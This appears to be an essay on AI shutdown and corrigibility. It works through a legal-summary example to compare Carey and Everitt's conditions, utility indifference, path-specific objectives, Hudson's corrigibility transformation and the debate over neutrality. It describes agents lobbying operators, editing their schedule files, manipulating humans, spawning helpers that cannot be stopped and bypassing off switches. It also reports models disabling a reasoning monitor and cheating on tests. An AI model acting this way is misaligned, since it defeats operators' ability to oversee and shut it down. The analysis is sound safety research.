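Requiring two people to approve a renewal can give the agent more to gain from lobbying than requiring one. Suppose each person independently approves 35% of the time, or 75% after being lobbied. If a single effort sways both, it raises the chance of a late run from 12% to 56%, a gain of 44 percentage points, compared with 40 for one approver. If the agent has to lobby each person separately, swaying one adds only 14 percentage points, worth 0.84 points of score, and swaying both adds 2.64 points of score for twice the effort. In that case, neither option is worth the effort to the score-maximiser.

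### Carey and Everitt's two decisions

These procedures all leave the agent some way to reach the people who decide. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what an agent would have to do for those people to stay in control. Their model is a chain of five variables:

*D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*

The agent makes an early decision, *D*₁, which can affect the human's instruction, *H*, where *H* = 0 is an instruction to shut down. The agent responds to the instruction with a later decision, *D*₂. *S* records whether the agent and any helpers it has created actually shut down, with *S* = 0 if they do, and *U* is how well things turn out for the human. For example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep a user talking can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore a request to stop and open a new chat window.

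Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the instruction is to shut down, or P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level of welfare, which the model sets at zero.

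Obedience guarantees only what happens after the instruction. The "do" in its formula means that the modeller sets the instruction directly, so how the human came to give it makes no difference. An agent is therefore fully obedient even if it lobbied for the late schedule, provided it would have stopped early if told to.

Vigilance and caution also constrain the early decision. An agent violates vigilance if its lobbying leads operators to approve a run they would be better off stopping. It violates caution if it makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would do harm. Neither condition forbids influence in itself. Suppose the agent has already given up 2 points of work to lobby for the late schedule, and a late run would tie up hardware that the operators value at 8 points. The late run is worth 7 − 8 = −1 to them and the early run is worth 1, so approving the late run violates vigilance.

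If the hardware is worth only 4 points, the late run is worth 3 and the early run is still worth 1. Approving the late run now satisfies vigilance, and the agent also meets the other two conditions. Yet without the lobbying, a late run would have been worth 5. Vigilance depends only on the outcomes still available when the human gives the instruction, so the points already lost don't count. It also allows people to request shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent can lobby for an *earlier* schedule without violating it.

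Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions permit some manipulation if enough good comes with it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average, which is a weaker guarantee than not interfering with the human's choice.

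Designers could tell an agent to do its task as well as possible subject to these conditions. But vigilance and caution both depend on what the human really values. Designers who could specify that precisely would have much less need for a shutdown instruction.

### Utility indifference at the setting stage

Utility indifference is meant to remove the motive for influence without defining anyone's values. It gives the agent a compensating reward when people tell it to shut down, so that it expects as much from shutting down as from continuing. In the legal-summary example, the compensation for an early schedule is 6 points. Under either schedule, the agent gets 9 points if it leaves the default alone and 7 if it influences the default, so it leaves the default alone.

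At its first decision, this agent maximises what it expects to achieve if nobody shuts it down, so it neglects early shutdown. It would choose a plan that scores 0 on an early run and 9.1 on a late one over a plan that scores 3 and 9. As Carey and Everitt point out, it might also create helpers that nobody can stop, because it doesn't prepare for the instruction to stop.

The method also encourages the agent to manage the news. The conditional default that gives late runs only to rich cases raises the average late score from 9 to 10, so an agent with utility indifference would give up nearly one point of work to get that default adopted.

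### Objectives that leave out effects on the schedule

A more selective approach is to reward the agent for its actions' effects on the work but not for their effects on the schedule. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for *delicate* state, which is any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Designers may also leave something out of the reward because it is somebody else's responsibility, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences. A shutdown schedule fits this description well.

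"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" draws the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. The path-specific objective cuts the arrows from the action to the delicate state. It scores each action as though that state had turned out as it would have under some default action.

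If the default action is to leave the schedule alone, the objective uses the original odds of 65% and 35% to score every action. Influencing the default is then worth 3.10, and leaving the schedule alone is worth 5.10. With the same change, function A gives 6.95 for influencing the default and 8.95 for leaving the schedule alone, and function B gives 10.25 and 12.25. Leaving the schedule alone now scores higher under both functions. An inertial agent with this objective would even stop an already running routine for influencing the default, because stopping it would recover the lost work and the objective would use the same odds either way.

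The objective also handles two cases that Neutrality+ gets wrong. A conditional default for rich cases brings no benefit, because late runs still count as equally likely for rich and thin cases. An agent that is unsure of its own access gains nothing from a serious attempt to edit its schedule, because the attempt lowers the average late score from 8 to 7.75. Under Neutrality+, the same attempt appeared to raise the score to 8.63.

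One drawback is that the agent plans with odds that may be out of date. Suppose its good work has led the operators to make a late run 75% likely, and it can give up a point on an early run to gain a point on a late one. At the real odds, the trade would gain 0.5 points on average, but the agent still uses a 35% chance of a late run, so it expects to lose 0.3 points and refuses.

The objective is also hard to compute. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects when they extend beyond a single time step, so designers need a trustworthy causal model. Developers could imitate the objective during training by drawing the schedule at fixed odds, regardless of what the agent does. But the agent might then learn only that it can't influence the schedule during training.

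An agent with no incentive to influence its shutdown default can still influence it unintentionally. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. An operator's choice of schedule may be less stable, since even an innocent habit like saving notes can change it.

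Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent benefits from manipulating a human, regardless of how this affects the human's instruction. The agent manipulates the human under both utility indifference and causal indifference, a path-specific method, even though neither method gives it a reason to change the instruction. The manipulated human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, and is worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

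### Hudson's free refusal

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a method that removes an agent's reason to influence whether it receives an update. The method gives the agent an easier way to avoid updates, then trains it not to use that option. It applies to any update that people send through designated channels, including an order to shut down.

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any such update for free.
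2. For each action, predict how well the agent would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. Reward the action by that prediction, whether or not the agent refuses, and add a small bonus if it accepts. Train the agent to care only about the reward for its current step.

An agent that can refuse updates without losing anything has no reason to spend effort preventing them, so it can be expected to get on with its work. The bonus then gives it a reason to accept updates. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

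Suppose the early schedule reaches the agent as an order through a designated channel. If the agent refused it, the run would always be late, so leaving the default alone is worth 9 and influencing it is worth 7. The agent therefore leaves the default alone and accepts whichever schedule it receives. But if the operators write the schedule into a configuration file that isn't a designated channel, the predictions still include the file's effect. Leaving the default alone is then worth 5.10 and influencing it is worth 5.50, so the agent edits the file.

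The table compares the objectives in two situations. In one, influencing the default takes 2 points off the work. In the other, the agent can get the conditional default for rich cases without effort.

| What the agent maximises | Leave alone, or make late more likely | Leave alone, or get the conditional default |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5.10 or 5.50 | 5.10 or 5.45 |
| Utility indifference | 9 or 7 | 9 or 10 |
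| Path-specific objective | 5.10 or 3.10 | 5.10 or 5.10 |
| Hudson's method, schedule sent through a designated channel | 9 or 7 | 9 or 9 |
| Hudson's method, schedule set elsewhere | 5.10 or 5.50 | 5.10 or 5.45 |

A tie means the agent might still exert influence when doing so takes no effort. Hudson therefore recommends building the update channels so that disrupting them always takes at least a little effort. Like utility indifference, the method also scores the work as if the run will continue, so an early shutdown may leave a poor summary.

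Hudson's main language-model experiment comes close to testing early influence. Three models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected a plan to cheat, shut them down before they could submit code. When the models could disable the monitor beforehand, they did so 73% of the time. When they were given the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%.

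The models still cheated in about 92% of runs with the transformed goal, and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. This is the intended result, since the method leaves the original goal unchanged. But the models were given the goal in a prompt rather than trained to have it, so the experiment may mostly measure how well they follow instructions.

### Influence that operators want

Operators often need the agent's advice to choose a good schedule, because the agent may be the only one who has read the case. But only the operators know how urgently they need the hardware.

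*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a human and an AI assistant each know something the other doesn't. In its example, the two want to delete some files and agree on the outcome they want. Only the human knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one its code is suited to.

| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
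|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the human's best policy is to allow it only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. So an assistant that shares the human's goals can still have a reason to bypass the off switch.

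If the assistant can honestly tell the human which code it has, the human can make every decision and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less often than it would with none, so a tick-box form that lets an agent report only part of what it knows does not guarantee that it will defer.

A ban on influence would rule out this kind of advice, and the path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to offer it. Carey and Everitt similarly criticize causal indifference for not encouraging the agent to inform the human properly. Operators could reward accurate estimates of how long a job will take, but an agent that estimates 110,000 steps can make the estimate come true by working slowly. Hudson faces a similar problem with the predictions in the transformation, and suggests making two predictors compete so that neither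 gains by steering the outcome. For schedules, a simpler check is to get an estimate from a separate model that won't do the work.

### Successors without the safeguard

An agent could accept the early schedule and start a helper that finishes the summary after the agent has stopped. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the agent hasn't shut down until the helper stops too. An agent with causal indifference avoids creating helpers that nobody can stop, because it prepares for an order to shut down.

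Hudson extends the free refusal to updates for every agent that the original one creates. The extended method also penalises the original agent for creating agents that lack the same property, by more than it could gain from any other choice. This assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents. As a short-term approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on a goal without the property. This list would miss an agent that starts an existing model with a prompt recommending a long run.

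Thornley concedes that neutrality doesn't stop an agent from creating helpers if they improve the work at every run length. But the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require training. People could watch for that training, and it might give the agent an alignment problem of its own. This argument is weaker when the agent can call another company's model.

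### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that training agents to be neutral about shutdown imposes a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his gridworld example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the gridworld. An agent trained for neutrality chooses at random between the short run and the long one.

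Both agents get full marks on the usefulness measure used by the researchers who developed the training, because it compares an agent only with the best possible run of the same length. But the neutral agent collects fewer coins on average. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and the ordinary agent gets two. If the long run yields ten, the neutral agent averages 5.5 and the ordinary agent gets ten. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps choosing at random however valuable the long run becomes.

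In the legal-summary example, an agent that chooses at random between schedules averages 6 points, while one that always takes the late schedule gets 9. The loss is much smaller at the setting stage, where a neutral agent gets 5.10 instead of 5.50. The operators can also avoid most of the loss by choosing the late schedule themselves when they want better work. The loss is therefore largest when people want the agent to decide for itself how long to run.

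Thornley argues that neutral agents stay useful because they can still pursue almost any goal within a run of a given length. They behave like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die but still saves money and avoids injury. In one of Thornley's examples, a litter-collecting robot can either cross a busy road immediately, with a 50% chance of being destroyed, or wait one step for the traffic to clear. People will send the shutdown signal after the same number of steps either way, so the runs count as equally long even if a car destroys the robot first. Waiting is worth 3 and crossing is worth 2 on average, so the robot waits.

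Thornley accepts that neutral agents will sometimes be reckless about actions that get them shut down, such as stealing. Since the agents don't resist shutdown, people can shut them down and retrain them to care about whatever they neglected. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that are tolerable if they happen only once.

Hudson also objects that neutral agents treat very small chances of surviving a shutdown order as though they were certain. Suppose an early shutdown is 99.9% likely, and the agent can give up 1 point on an early run to gain 1.1 points on a late one. If points count equally for both run lengths, an agent with Neutrality+ takes the trade and nearly always loses a point. Designers can reduce this problem by giving unlikely run lengths less weight, but they have to set the weights in advance.

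Thorstad also objects that nobody has yet shown the danger that would justify the tax. A formal argument for the danger by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad replies that models generalise better than this, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He also argues that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will take it seriously.

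That last argument applies only once people have made a request. At the setting stage they haven't yet, and the agent may be able to affect whether they ever do. Thorstad includes attempts to prevent shutdown requests in his definition of the problem but sets aside manipulation and deception, so his reply doesn't settle whether agents would influence their defaults. But his demand for evidence applies equally to early influence, since no experiment has yet shown it causing serious harm.
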